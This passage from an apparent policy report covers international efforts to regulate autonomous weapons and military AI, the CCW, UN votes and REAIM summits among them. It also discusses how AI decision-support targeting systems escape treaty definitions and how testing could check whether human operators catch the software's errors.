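Countries have gone outside the CCW before to get stronger rules, negotiating the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions in separate talks where no opponent had a veto. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would not bind Russia, China or the United States if they stayed out, though it could influence what their allies buy. Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the issue to the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, said that no weapon, technology or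 method of war should put hostilities beyond human control.

### General Assembly votes and voluntary commitments

No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are recommendations. Its 2023 and 2024 resolutions affirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons. The 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States also voted against. The resolutions kept up political pressure but set no standard for testing.

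The American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more useful to a tester. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Sweden and most NATO members, but not Russia or China. Endorsing states make a political commitment to give each military AI system a specific, well-defined use and to test it rigorously for that use throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or receives continual updates, they should also check that its critical safety features have not got worse. A depot's detector or a planning assistant could be assessed against these principles, but nobody checks whether states follow them.

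The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began as an attempt to include more of the major powers. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The call warned that adopting AI too late could bring military disadvantage, and that adopting it without enough research, testing and assurance could cause unintended harm. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states, but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that listed rigorous test protocols and continuous monitoring among the measures to develop.

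At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China did not. The signatories supported risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. The commitments to testing became somewhat more concrete from summit to summit, but the states with the largest AI programmes stopped signing them.

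### Systems that choose targets without firing

The CCW talks cover weapons, and under the December 2025 draft a weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it finds, chooses and attacks a target with no operator stepping in. A system in which software picks the target and a person approves it falls outside this definition, even if the approval takes five seconds. The ICRC likewise says that its position paper does not cover decision-support systems.

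Suppose such a system scans 10,000 vehicles and recommends 50 for attack, and an officer approves 45. The software has excluded the 9,950 it did not recommend without human review. It has also selected the information shown beside each of the 50. If it mislabels a bus as a troop carrier, the officer may see only that label and a blurred image. The disputed accounts of targeting in Gaza concern this kind of arrangement, in which the rules require a person's approval but how well that person checks the recommendations is uncertain.

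A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could encourage weak human control, because a manufacturer could avoid the treaty's limits on targets, area and duration by adding a button that a soldier must press before each attack. If the soldier lacks the time or information to find errors, civilians may be less safe than with a properly restricted autonomous weapon. The law of war would still apply to every attack, but the treaty's duties to test the system and reduce automation bias would not.

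The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the Arms Control Association points out that it does not ban AI in nuclear targeting. An AI system could therefore shape the options from which a president chooses. The Seoul blueprint goes further and calls for human control over actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use.

States could extend the treaty to decision-support systems, but those that already oppose rules for weapons would probably resist rules for headquarters software even more. Such software also ranges from map displays to programs that list people to attack, so one set of limits would be too strict for some of it and too loose for the rest. A narrower rule could apply to any system that proposes specific targets, whether or not a person approves the attack. It could require tests of how many wrong proposals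 real operators reject.

The AutoPractices project, led by Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark, approaches the gap through everyday military practice. It proposes guidance, developed with people who build, use and regulate decision-support systems, for preserving human agency throughout a system's life. Human agency here roughly means people's capacity to understand a situation, weigh the options and act on their own judgement. This approach requires engineers to consider the operator's role while they design the system, and commanders to give staff enough time and training to question the system.

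Armed forces could adopt such guidance without waiting for consensus in Geneva, and it covers planning and targeting tools that a weapons treaty would miss. But a force can ignore it, or follow it on paper while officers approve targets out of habit. A buyer could reduce that risk by making each practice measurable. To test for "enough time to question a recommendation", for example, testers could plant the same errors in each trial, vary the time available, and find the shortest time in which officers still catch them.
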